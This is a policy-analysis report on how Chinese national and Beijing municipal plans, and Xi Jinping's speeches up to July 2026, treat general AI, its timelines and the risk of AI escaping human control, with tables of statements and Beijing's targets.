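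The drafters may have seen chips as the way to reach general AI. Advanced AI needs advanced chips whatever route it takes, so a state short of them could reasonably use its strongest language for the shortage and let laboratories choose research directions. The plan's text doesn't rule this out, but the drafters gave other reasons for wanting chips, including secure supply chains and industrial upgrading, and nowhere tied chips to general AI.

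One entry in the plan's box of frontier research projects is less cautious and calls for building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (构建类脑通用智能系统). "Build" is a much firmer verb than "explore", and the plan's usual English-language readers have paid the entry little attention. It appears under brain science, after work on how the brain functions and on treating brain diseases. The box's separate AI entry covers chips, software, model architectures, interpretable algorithms and safety technology, and does not mention general intelligence.

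The significance of this phrase is unclear. Brain-inspired computing has been in Chinese AI plans since at least 2017, and the phrase may be a brain-research programme's name for its own long-term aim. It comes with no date, definition or stated level of ability, so a research group could deliver such a "system" that falls far short of AGI. But it does show that at least some of the people who supplied text for the plan see general intelligence as something to build and expect neuroscience to help. It also counts against reading the "explore" clause in the same document to mean that the state has no project in this area.

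### Whether "explore" shows doubt about scaling

The leading American companies have relied heavily on scaling, or training larger models with more data and computing power. Schaefer of Trivium China suggests that the cautious verb shows Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling is the only route to more general AI. She adds that officials may be reluctant to tie national strategy to a contested concept. AI Safety in China interprets the verb similarly and also cites the plan's support for both general and industry-specific models.

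The verb supports this reading only slightly, since "explore" is also used about school holidays, where it doesn't imply technical doubt. The noun adds little, because Chinese nouns have no plural ending. 路径 can mean "path" or "paths", and the English plural is the translator's choice. The drafters did stress variety in the chapter on future industries, where they asked officials to explore "diverse" (多元) technical routes, but they left that word out of the general AI clause.

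The surrounding text is better evidence. Embodied and swarm intelligence come just before the clause, and neither is mainly a matter of training a bigger language model. The plan also calls for new model architectures and more efficient training, and it separately supports brain-inspired systems. Together these look like support for several approaches at once. But officials are also to study the case for ultra-large computing clusters, which is what a country would do if it thought scaling might work and wanted to keep the option. Export controls could also explain the interest in efficiency, because laboratories that can't buy enough chips need methods that use less computing power, whatever they believe about scaling. At most, the plan supports the conclusion that officials had not settled on scaling as the only way, and it doesn't show that they had decided against it.

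### What the plan assumes about the economy

The plan's economic targets also suggest that planners did not expect AGI by 2030. The instruction to explore general AI runs to the end of 2030, and Amodei's forecast for an equivalent to AGI falls well inside that period. Yet the plan's assumptions about 2030 are ordinary. GDP growth should stay within a "reasonable range", labour productivity should grow faster than GDP, and urban unemployment should stay below 5.5%. Average income per person is to double between 2020 and 2035, which needs growth of about 4.7% a year. Planners who expected AGI by 2030 would probably have included at least a scenario for much faster growth or much higher unemployment. They do ask officials to monitor AI's effect on jobs, but they also count on AI to create jobs.

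This is probably the plan's best evidence against a belief in near AGI, though it has limits. Governments seldom build a disputed technical forecast into their economic targets, even when some officials believe it, and Chinese planners gain nothing by promising growth that may not come. Chinese plans have also underestimated speed before. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the DigiChina forum that the country's clean-energy plans tend to "under promise, over deliver", and that it added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in the five years of the last plan. Modest wording in 2021 did not stop a very fast build-out once manufacturers and local governments had reasons to go ahead. The modest wording about general AI in 2026 is therefore a fair guide to what the planners were willing to commit to, but a much poorer one to what Chinese laboratories will do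 by 2030.

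## What Xi Jinping and the Politburo have said about AI

The top leaders' own statements are a better guide to what they believe about AI than a Five-Year Plan, which has many drafters and can include half a sentence the leaders haven't thought much about. There are few such statements, and the table has six of the most important from between October 2018 and July 2026. General AI appears in only one of them, from April 2023, and none contains a date for it.

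The biggest change is in how Xi talks about risk. In 2018 he used the standard formula that AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable". In July 2026 he publicly called for measures to prevent loss of control (失控), meaning AI acting in ways that people do not intend or cannot stop.

| Date and setting | On what AI can do | On risk | General AI | Any date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018, study session on AI | Calls for its "healthy development" | Should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" | No | None known |
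| 28 April 2023, meeting on the economy | Nothing | "Risk prevention" | Yes, one sentence | None |
| 25 April 2025, study session on AI | A "strategic technology" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | No | None |
| 30 January 2026, study session on future industries | Nothing specific to AI | Technology getting out of control | No | 2026 to 2030, for future industries |
| 8 July 2026, national science conference | "Flourishing", with breakthroughs in many technologies at once | A "double-edged sword" | No | 2035, for becoming a science and technology power |
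| 17 July 2026, World AI Conference | "Thinking machines" | "Inherent and secondary" risks; "loss of control" | No | Five years, for help to developing countries |

### One sentence in an economic readout

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, about 15 months after the State Council released its AI plan. It held the next one six and a half years later, in 2025. In a note to Xinhua's report on the 2025 session, the CSET translators say that the Politburo has held a study session roughly every six weeks under Xi, so it must have held some fifty on other subjects between the two. In the same period, ChatGPT appeared and Chinese companies built their own large models. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) estimates that technology in general accounts for about a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions, up from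 around 15% between 2018 and 2023.

General AI came up at the Politburo's routine quarterly meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023, which some summaries wrongly describe as a study session. CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023) covers first-quarter growth of 4.5%, housing, foreign investment and jobs for graduates, and mentions no expert lecture. The report has one sentence on general AI, which ends with an instruction to officials to "pay attention to risk prevention".

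"Risk prevention" in the readout probably referred to what chatbots might write, and there is little reason to think it meant AI escaping human control. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Jiang and Feng note in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* that Baidu, Alibaba, NetEase and SenseTime had since launched similar products. Earlier in April, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had drafted rules requiring developers to submit generative AI products for a security assessment before public release. The regulator was concerned about content on subversion, violence or pornography.

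This context suggests that "general AI" in the sentence means ChatGPT and its competitors. But the regulator's draft was about generative AI, and the readout used a broader, more ambitious term when that narrower one was available. The phrase may refer to something beyond the chatbots of 2023, or it may just be the one Chinese commentators were applying to ChatGPT at the time.

It is also unclear how much of the sentence was Xi's. He chaired the meeting, but Xinhua attributed the sentence to the meeting as a whole. ChinaTalk's view that this was the first time "AGI" had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi himself is therefore slightly too strong. The leaders evidently approved the wording, but Xi may not have chosen it.

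### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo held its second AI study session on 25 April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's models had impressed foreign competitors. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, whom Toner describes in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* as an "old-school" machine learning researcher who works on computer vision and pattern recognition. She takes the choice as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models or AGI. One lecturer is weak evidence, but the content of the readout fits her view.

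Xi wanted China to make full use of the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), the Party's name for concentrating state, company and laboratory resources on a chosen technology. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and basic software, and AI work "strongly oriented toward applications". The policy tools he listed included tax, government procurement, intellectual property, finance for technology companies and AI education at every stage of schooling. He also said AI should lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research.

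The readout uses "controllable" in two senses. AI itself should be safe, reliable and controllable, as in 2018. The hardware and software on which AI runs should be 自主可控, translated as "autonomously controllable", which DigiChina's editor explains as free of problematic foreign dependencies. This second use is about reliance on foreign technology such as American chips, not about worries over controlling AI.

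Specialists disagreed about how urgent the leaders thought the competition was. Loke thought that China hoped to win through adoption, noting that after ChatGPT the government worked on market reform and on access to computing power and data instead of putting key resources behind "handpicked AGI champions". Triolo thought that the leadership probably saw falling behind on AI as an existential threat, and that the Chinese side increasingly believed the United States meant to race to AGI and use the advantage against China.

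Xi's words give some support to both interpretations. He spoke of seizing a "critical moment" to win superiority in AI, which sounds like a race. But he asked for chips, software, data and uses in industry, and nothing in the readout concerns AGI, American or Chinese. Triolo's interpretation depends largely on the export controls and on what American companies were saying. It may be right about the leaders' mood, but it is harder to check against the text.

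Risk had its own paragraph, which Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI considered unusual for a document at this level. They also said it was the first time the Chinese leadership had called AI's risks "unprecedented". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. Xi asked for laws and ethical norms, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The exact phrase was new, but Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. Xi gave no example of an AI emergency. Wagner and Zhou doubted that the session would speed up safety standards, since the standards bodies already had detailed workplans.

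In the months that followed, Xi spoke of AI in grander terms. On 1 November 2025, he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that technologies such as AI were "opening new horizons for humanity" (Xi, 2025, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*). TechRadar (2026) reported that at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. Those technologies took decades to spread, and a Party leader who saw AI the same way would naturally concentrate on diffusion. But the comparisons are weak evidence about his view of AGI timelines, because people who expect AGI soon also compare it to the industrial revolution.

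### January 2026: a warning missing from the readout

Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo on 30 January 2026, at a study session on "future industries" where Yu Xiaohui of the state research institute CAICT lectured. *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), published by the American think tank CSIS, includes the readout in Chinese and English. On this point, the readout contains only an instruction to "guard against related risks".

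The speech itself was more specific. A Chinese university's website had posted the full text by June as Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026) (Planning Ahead for and Developing Future Industries). In it, Xi calls for the same monitoring, warning and emergency systems as in April 2025. He also tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical lapses and the misuse of data.

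The January warning concerned technology in general. Xi named the main fields for 2026 to 2030 as quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and sixth-generation mobile networks. Only embodied intelligence is a form of AI, and other technologies, such as engineered microbes, can also get out of control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, also reads the warning as an alarm about future technologies as a whole.

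In the full text, Xi also told officials to weigh national needs against the maturity of each technology, and to do easy things before hard ones and near things before distant ones. He warned local governments against blindly following trends and "burning money". He wanted officials to explore several technical routes and adjust as results came in. The Five-Year Plan took the same approach to future industries in March. Xi seems to favour hedging on frontier technology of any kind, so the plan's instruction to "explore" paths to general AI may owe more to this habit than to any judgement about how AGI will come about.

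### The science conference of 8 July 2026

Xi's next major statement was to about 4,300 scientists and officials at a joint meeting for the national science prizes, the two academies and the national science association. It contains his strongest language on AI as a state project. He wanted the state to arrange "major engineering programs and major projects" in frontier fields, and he listed AI first, ahead of quantum technology and the life sciences, according to the translation in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. This is considerably firmer than exploring paths. But he was talking about AI as a whole, and he did not describe what such a project should build.

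Xi described AI's key elements as data, computing power and algorithms, and its foundation as theoretical progress in neuroscience, cognitive science, computational science and mathematics. This description fits both the Five-Year Plan's entry on brain-inspired general intelligence and large models, which depend on those three key elements. "The situation both inspires and presses upon us," he added. He set 2035 as the deadline for China to become a science and technology power, a goal that covers every field of research.

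Safety was the last of Xi's six points. He called AI and other frontier technologies a "double-edged sword" whose effects were becoming more apparent, and he asked for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the full Chinese text, which doesn't contain the word 失控 (loss of control).

### The Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had spoken in person at the annual event. Heads of state and government and the UN secretary-general attended. Xi spoke about openness and growth, security and control, respect for different civilisations, and global governance.

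Xi opened with the question that drew the most attention, before making these points. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), the official English version, gives it as "How to get along with thinking machines?", which implies that thinking machines already exist. The Chinese is 当机器开始思考, which the newsletter Sinocism translates more literally in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026) as "when machines begin to think". That phrase could refer to the future on its own, but Xi probably wasn't forecasting anything. The question is one of four with the same grammar, and the other three are about things already happening, namely algorithms taking part in decisions, technology challenging ethics and a widening divide between countries. The line is rhetoric about a general trend, not an official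 finding that AI can think.

The passage on control is more substantial and should be checked against the Chinese in the bilingual text of Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Its heading uses the old phrase 安全可控 (secure and controllable), which Arcesati notes can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi then removed much of the ambiguity by saying that AI should always be "under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下), which cannot mean a preference for domestic technology. He also called AI a "trusted tool for humanity", which is different from describing it as a machine that people have to learn to get along with.

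In the same passage he asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). 内生 means arising from within and 衍生 means derived, so "secondary" here doesn't mean less important. The natural interpretation is that some risks come from the technology itself, and others from its use and its effects on society. Arcesati sees the distinction as a sign that Xi may be worried about flaws in the design of models and about AI behaving unpredictably, but she does not think it settles the matter. That seems right, because a model that invents facts or reproduces biased data also has an inherent flaw, and Xi gave no examples.

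Near the end Xi used the phrase 防范失控, or "forestall loss of control". Arcesati identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must improve (越要及时完善). The official English version loses this link and has officials "constantly" refining such measures while AI advances at "staggering speed". The Chinese wording, in which precautions should keep pace with the technology, is the closest any of these statements comes to a view about timing, but it gives no year and no level of ability at which the measures should be ready.

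Two other phrases could lead a reader to overestimate how close Xi is to the AI safety debates of American laboratories. One is his call to shape the values of AI with "humanity's common values". This resembles alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, but Xi used the phrase in a point about cultural diversity and respect for different civilisations. The other is "loss of control", which doesn't require AGI, since a much more limited software agent with access to a company's systems could do serious damage. Agents were the theme of the conference, and the Cyberspace Administration released an initiative on governing them at about the same time. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended, describes forums on whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. Officials in the hall most likely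 had agents of this kind in mind.

### Whether Xi has used the term "general AI" himself

Xi's main statements on AI after April 2023 do not use the term 通用人工智能 (general AI). The April 2025 statement is available only as a readout, but three from 2026 are available in full. At an international AI conference in Shanghai, Xi mentioned the Five-Year Plan and AI Plus, and said that the core industries of the "smart economy" were worth over a trillion yuan. He did not repeat the plan's clause on general AI, then four months old, though the conference would have been an obvious place to do so.

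Xi may have used the term "general AI" in remarks the Party hasn't published. He may also avoid it in front of foreigners because it sounds like joining an American race. That would explain his word choice in Shanghai better than at the January session or the science conference, where he was addressing his own officials. The simplest conclusion is that planners, city governments and scientists use the term, and Xi has allowed it without adopting it.

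The full texts also show what the summaries leave out. In January the readout's editors replaced loss of control with "related risks". On 8 July the news report's paragraph on safety mentioned neither AI nor the double-edged sword. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary of the Shanghai speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept "always under human control" but left out the sentence about forestalling loss of control. The editors probably cut for length, because the authorities also published the complete texts. But in all three cases they cut the sharpest wording on risk, which makes it more likely that Xi also said something stronger in April 2025 than Xinhua reported.

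### A change of belief, or a bid for standing

Xiaomeng Lu of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group sees the July statements as a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argues in the second DigiChina forum that while Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, China wants to be a credible global leader, which requires engaging with concerns that other countries share. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

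Her argument contains two separate explanations. Better models could make officials worry more, since the systems that might get out of control would now be Chinese. They could also make a reputation for safety more valuable abroad, particularly in countries deciding whose AI to buy, even if nobody in Beijing had become more worried.

Much about the Shanghai speech fits the second explanation. Lu stresses how prominently Xi placed the risks, but their placement varied with the audience. Xi made control the second of four points when he addressed foreign dignitaries, but he had put safety last of six for Chinese scientists the week before and last of five for the Politburo in January. Right after calling for human control, he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to placing one country's security above that of others, presumably aiming at American restrictions.

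Xi's concrete pledges were all about development, with none for research on keeping AI under control. He said China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, build AI application centres with six regional groupings, and extend a weather-warning system to 30 countries. He also celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Schaefer regards as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Costigan thinks that policymakers in Washington were not the target audience. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, took Xi's attendance as a sign that AI had become a central part of geopolitical strategy.

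The January speech is the best evidence that Xi was motivated by more than reputation. He was speaking to the Politburo, with no foreign audience, and the readout omitted the phrase about loss of control, so it earned him no credit abroad at the time. However, the January warning was about technology in general, and the remedy of monitoring, early warning and emergency response had been almost the same since April 2025. The new elements in July were that he connected loss of control to AI and did so in public. A modest increase in real concern, which Xi then found useful to display in Shanghai, would explain all of this better than either concern or reputation alone.

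Arcesati finds no clear sign in the speech or in other policy signals that China's leaders worry about alignment as Western AI safety researchers understand it. A Party journal essay published the day before the speech points to a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

Action at home would be better evidence than further speeches, though some of it would be ambiguous. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, even though Xi repeated his support for open source. Officials could introduce such rules because they fear losing control of AI, or equally because they want to keep Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. Arcesati raises the second possibility when discussing reports of possible restrictions on access to open models. State funding for technical research on keeping AI systems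 under control would be harder to explain as protectionism. In July 2026, Lu judged that China still emphasised the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

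## Beijing's 2023 measures for general AI

Beijing's city government announced 21 measures to promote general AI on 30 May 2023, at the closing ceremony of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference. The Politburo had mentioned general AI about a month earlier, in April. An implementation plan for 2023 to 2025 came out with the measures, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). Earlier in May, city agencies had launched a partnership plan to pool companies' computing power, data and money.

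In February 2023, ten weeks before the Politburo meeting, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau published a white paper pledging to help leading local companies match ChatGPT, as Caixin reported in *Beijing Government Pledges Support for Homegrown Answer to ChatGPT* (2023). The pledge covered large models and the software around them. The Politburo's April statement probably gave city officials a name and some political backing for work they already planned to do.

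### The 21 items

| Heading | Items | What the city offers | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1–3 | Access to commercial clouds, new public computing centres, one platform to manage them all | Teams training large models |
| Training data | 4–6 | Chinese-language datasets, bases for data training, a crowdsourcing platform for labelling | The same teams |
| Models and new routes | 7–11 | Support for algorithms, data tools, evaluation, software for AI chips, and research on other kinds of AI | Companies and research institutes |
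| Applications | 12–17 | Uses in government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving cars and city management | Companies looking for customers |
| Regulation | 18–21 | Pilots of lighter supervision, help with security assessments, data protection, ethics training | Companies that need approval for a product |

The Beijing Municipal Government's English version of the measures does not assign the items to particular agencies. The consultation draft of the companion plan, however, puts the vice-mayor for science in charge of a task force drawn from several departments. The draft, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, comes from the city's science and technology commission (北京市科委).

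Computing power was the most pressing problem, and Heide notes that one of the documents calls the need for it "urgent". The first item was the quickest to carry out, because cloud companies already had the chips and the city only had to make arrangements with them. The new public centres, which the draft places in the Haidian and Chaoyang districts, would take longer. By March 2025 the city's public AI computing platform had passed 10,000 petaflops, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025). (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.)

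The city promised to build Chinese-language training sets, support legal data trading through exchanges, and pay attention to data labelling. Heide adds that officials meant to explore opening more of the city's own data to developers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) reports that the city's data platform held over 180 datasets totalling more than 2,000 terabytes by June 2025.

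In the measures' section on applications, the city is a customer as well as a sponsor, offering its hospitals, service desks and traffic systems as places to try models. In finance, officials post problems for companies to solve in open competitions.

Most of the measures would be the same if the drafters had written "large models" instead of "general AI". In 20 of the 21 items, the term adds little beyond a link to the Politburo's vocabulary. The exception is item 11, on new paths to general AI, which gives officials a reason to fund research that a policy for the chatbot industry would have left out, such as work on brain-inspired intelligence. The city's English version gives no sum or deadline for that item.

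### The partnership plan

The economy bureau and two other agencies signed up 39 initial partners in five groups covering computing power, large models, data, applications and investment. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing enlists Chinese Big Tech firms Alibaba, Baidu to boost AI models* lists Baidu, Alibaba and the security company 360 among the model partners. Nine organisations, including the city's Big Data Centre, joined as data partners. Other companies could apply or be invited to join.

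The only planned suppliers of computing power were Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. According to Heide, the city's science and economic bodies would pool and subsidise the two suppliers' capacity, and large-model teams based in Beijing would have priority in using it. The city also planned to draw on capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Alibaba would be selling computing power to companies whose models competed with its own, which may be one reason the city wanted a second supplier and a public platform.

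The programme's yearly target was to put more than ten commercial applications of large language models into use in important settings. Although "general AI" is in the programme's title, a good customer-service bot could count towards this target, and officials in the economy bureau evidently had the chatbots of 2023 in mind.

### Evaluation, alignment and security assessment

Item 9 calls for benchmarks for large models and open platforms to run them. According to Heide, the city wanted independent, non-profit organisations to design the tests. The tests were to cover several dimensions and several types of data, which would help a buyer compare products. Item 9 does not include a measure of progress toward AGI, such as a list of cognitive tasks with human scores beside them, though it was the natural place for one.

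Heide also found support for "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐) and notes that leading AI companies treat it as a pillar of safety research. The phrase is unusual in a city's industrial policy, but it does not necessarily show concern about safety, since the same techniques make chatbots follow instructions and so make them easier to sell. The city's English version omits the phrase, and the consultation draft of the companion plan uses the word for alignment (对齐) in a different sense, to mean matching meanings across text, images and other data. The phrase does show that the drafters knew the research vocabulary and were willing to support the work.

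The security assessment clause concerns public opinion. It requires regulators to assess models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning the power to influence large numbers of people. The city's role is mostly to help companies pass, and officials promise regular contact and guidance on the assessment and on filing algorithms with the authorities. They also offer pilots in parts of the Zhongguancun technology zone of "inclusive and prudent" supervision, the usual phrase for regulating a new industry lightly.

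The draft companion plan goes a little further on ethics by proposing that experts recheck the ethics reviews of high-risk research. None of the four regulatory items in the city's English version deals with AI acting outside human control.

### A date for general AI in the companion plan

The implementation plan is mainly an industrial policy. Its targets for 2025 included a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan, growing by at least 10% a year, and related industries worth over 1 trillion yuan. The city also wanted five to ten new unicorns (private companies worth over a billion dollars), more than 10,000 high-level scholars, and to be largely independent of foreign suppliers for computing chips.

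These goals include a date for general AI, which the national plans lack. The draft calls for 通用人工智能雏形显现 by 2025, and China Daily's report on the issued plan translates this as "the emergence of a prototype for general artificial intelligence". "Prototype" is a bit too concrete. 雏形 means an embryonic or rudimentary form, and 显现 means to become visible, so a closer translation is "the first outlines of general AI appear". The city's two English versions, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023) and a second translation, omit this clause and all of the figures.

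One could fairly cite this line as evidence that Chinese officials expected AGI soon. In a published plan, a city government put an early form of general AI less than three years away, and it kept the line in the final text. Officials seem to have toned down the goal next to it. In the draft, the goal was for Beijing's theoretical framework for AI to be a leading one, but in China Daily's account of the issued plan, the framework only has to be "essentially established".

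But the goal has no definition, test or responsible body. If general AI means AI with many uses, ChatGPT arguably met the goal before the plan came out. If it means AGI, the word "embryonic" lets almost any impressive system count. The drafting note by the commission (北京市科委), *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, gives the three industry figures as its examples of concrete targets. None of the published targets measures progress toward AGI. Most likely, the scientists who advised on the plan thought general AI was starting to emerge, and officials saw no downside in agreeing.

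### The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

Some of the people the city funds use "general AI" to mean human-like intelligence. The best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun founded in September 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. Zhu, a specialist in computer vision and statistics, had taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's brochure says he returned to China as a "strategic scientist" for AI and that his long-term aim is a unified mathematical framework for the field.

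The institute was already two years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its name predates the 2023 fashion for general AI. It has become part of the national research system. In 2021 Zhu set up experimental undergraduate-style classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities. In 2023 the institute and Peking University founded a national key laboratory for "cross-media" general AI, with Zhu as director. A training programme that he initiated with the education ministry's support started the same year.

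Its best-known product is Tong Tong (通通), a simulated little girl that the institute presented in 2024 as the world's first "general intelligent person". The Zhongguancun Forum chose Tong Tong as one of its major achievements, and the city government mentioned it in its work report for that year. Tong Tong is the nearest thing to a candidate for the embryonic general AI in the implementation plan, but recognition from officials and a conference isn't evidence that it has any particular level of ability. In June 2025 the city government was still promising to "explore new paths" for developing general AI, which suggests that its officials didn't consider the problem close to solved.

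How much public money the institute receives is unclear, but other schemes give a rough sense of what the city and its districts spend on this kind of research. In the first item of its implementation plan, the city promises continued support for new research institutions that work on general agents. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2026 rules for computing vouchers (*算力券政策申报说明*) give such institutions a separate track for work on world models (models that predict how an environment will change), embodied intelligence, agents and AI for science. Companies on another track need a computing contract worth at least 20 million yuan to apply, while the institutions have no such minimum. The rules do not list general AI as a field.

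Zhongguancun Science City, Beijing's main technology district, proposed in 2025 to spend up to 300 million yuan a year on "disruptive" research such as new large-model architectures and brain-inspired intelligence, with up to 30 million for one project. The draft, *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, sets the same ceiling for computing subsidies to companies with promising models, so the district was prepared to spend as much on finding new approaches as on supporting the existing one. However, 300 million yuan (about 40 million dollars) is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

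### Whether the 2025 targets were met

Beijing passed its main industry target a year early, reporting a core AI industry of nearly 350 billion yuan for 2024. Output rose 25.3% in the first half of 2025, according to China Daily (2025), and the total for the year was about 450 billion yuan.

| Goal for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Core industry of 300 billion yuan | Met; about 450 billion |
| Growth of at least 10% a year | Exceeded in 2025 |
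| Over 10,000 high-level scholars | Probably met; the city counts 15,000 AI scholars |
| Five to ten new unicorns | Probably met; the city has about 40 in all |
| Basic independence in computing chips | Doubtful |
| First outlines of general AI | No way to tell |

The growth target was not demanding, since China's core AI industry had grown 18% in 2022, to 508 billion yuan, according to figures cited in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (Jin, 2023). Beijing's share of the national total seems to have fallen from half in 2024 to about 40% in 2025, the figure in 京报网's *人工智能有张“北京卷”* (2026), either because other places grew faster or because the counting method changed.

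The clearest doubts are about chips. In 2025 the Zhongguancun draft still offered to pay up to half the bill of companies that used domestic computing power, which suggests that companies were not choosing it on their own.

It is hard to know how much of the growth to credit to the measures. A spokesman for Zhipu, one of Beijing's leading model companies, praised the city's help with computing power, data and customers in 北京日报's *活力中国调研行丨产业规模再创新高，AI“第一城”群星闪耀* (2026), but he was talking to reporters on an official press tour. The city's AI fund had paid out 4.6 billion yuan by April 2026, according to the same article. In the first half of that year, the city's AI industry raised over 95 billion yuan, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). Public money may have mattered more in 2023, when investors were less keen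 and computing power was the bottleneck.

### Later city plans

The successor documents are mostly about using AI. In July 2024, a year before the national AI Plus opinions, three city bodies issued an AI Plus plan for 2024 and 2025. In CSET's translation, the plan is meant to carry out the two documents of May 2023. By the end of 2025 Beijing was to have three to five "independently controllable" foundation models, 100 excellent models for particular industries and 1,000 success stories. The city also wanted to become "AI-native" but did not define the term. Regulators had registered 241 large models in Beijing by June 2026, but registration allows a company to offer a model to the public, so the figure doesn't show how many are excellent.

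General AI reappears in the city's plan for robots and other embodied AI, the *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* from Beijing's science and technology commission (北京市科委). Its opening line calls embodied intelligence an important technical route to "achieving" (实现) general AI, which implies more clearly than anything in the 2023 measures that general AI does not yet exist. But the city could meet the plan's 2027 goals without general AI, using robots that do simple work such as carrying boxes. The goals are at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale uses and over 10,000 robots.

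In January 2026 the city of Beijing released an action plan to grow its core AI industry to more than 1 trillion yuan within two years (Xinhua, *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan*, 2026). The State Council's 2017 plan had set the same target for the whole country by 2030. The city also wants a cluster of more than 100,000 domestic chips, over 20 new unicorns and more than 10 new stock market listings.

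The 2027 date for a trillion-yuan AI industry is hard to take literally. Growing from 450 billion to 1 trillion yuan in two years requires growth of about 49% a year. But the city's target for 2026 is only 550 billion, according to *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026), so the industry would have to grow by about 80% in 2027. The city's Five-Year Plan, which its legislature approved later in January, also calls for a trillion-yuan AI cluster, but by 2030. That would take growth of about 17% a year, which is slower than the industry's recent growth. Chinese officials may use the earlier date to encourage faster growth and treat the later one as the real commitment.

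The most technically ambitious document since 2023 is the set of measures on AI agents that Beijing issued on 23 July 2026. Officials will support new model architectures and training methods for online learning, lifelong learning and "autonomous evolution", according to Xinhua's *中 베이징, 에이전트 주도 발전 가속화...10개 지원 조치 발표* (2026). "Autonomous evolution" sounds like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but it may well mean something more modest. Beijing Daily's article on the press tour, for example, describes Zhipu's GLM-5.1 as "self-evolving" while it works on a single task for eight hours. Still, the city announced support for models that change themselves six days after Xi had called in Shanghai for measures to prevent loss of control. Beijing's measures do include a section on governing agents.

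Two city plans from September 2026 cover the period to 2030. The AI passage of the industry plan, as quoted in JRJ's *北京：推动全栈自主和全域应用 抢占人工智能全球竞争制高点* (2026), sets out the city's aims to seize the "commanding heights" of global competition in AI, prepare early for world models, and move agents toward carrying out tasks on their own. The passage doesn't use the term general AI. The digital economy plan, Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, includes a numerical indicator for AI, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) generated per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The city wants to raise it from 5 million in 2025 to 20 million in 2030. This indicator measures how efficiently Beijing's data centres use electricity to run models, and it could rise without the models becoming more capable.

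## Shanghai and the other local governments

Shanghai published its main AI measures on 20 October 2023, almost five months after Beijing. The title, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023—2025年）* (2023) (several measures to promote the innovative development of large AI models), refers to large models instead of general AI. Five city bodies issued the measures: the commissions for the economy, planning and science, the local Party office for cyberspace, and the finance bureau, whose signature made the funding promises more credible.

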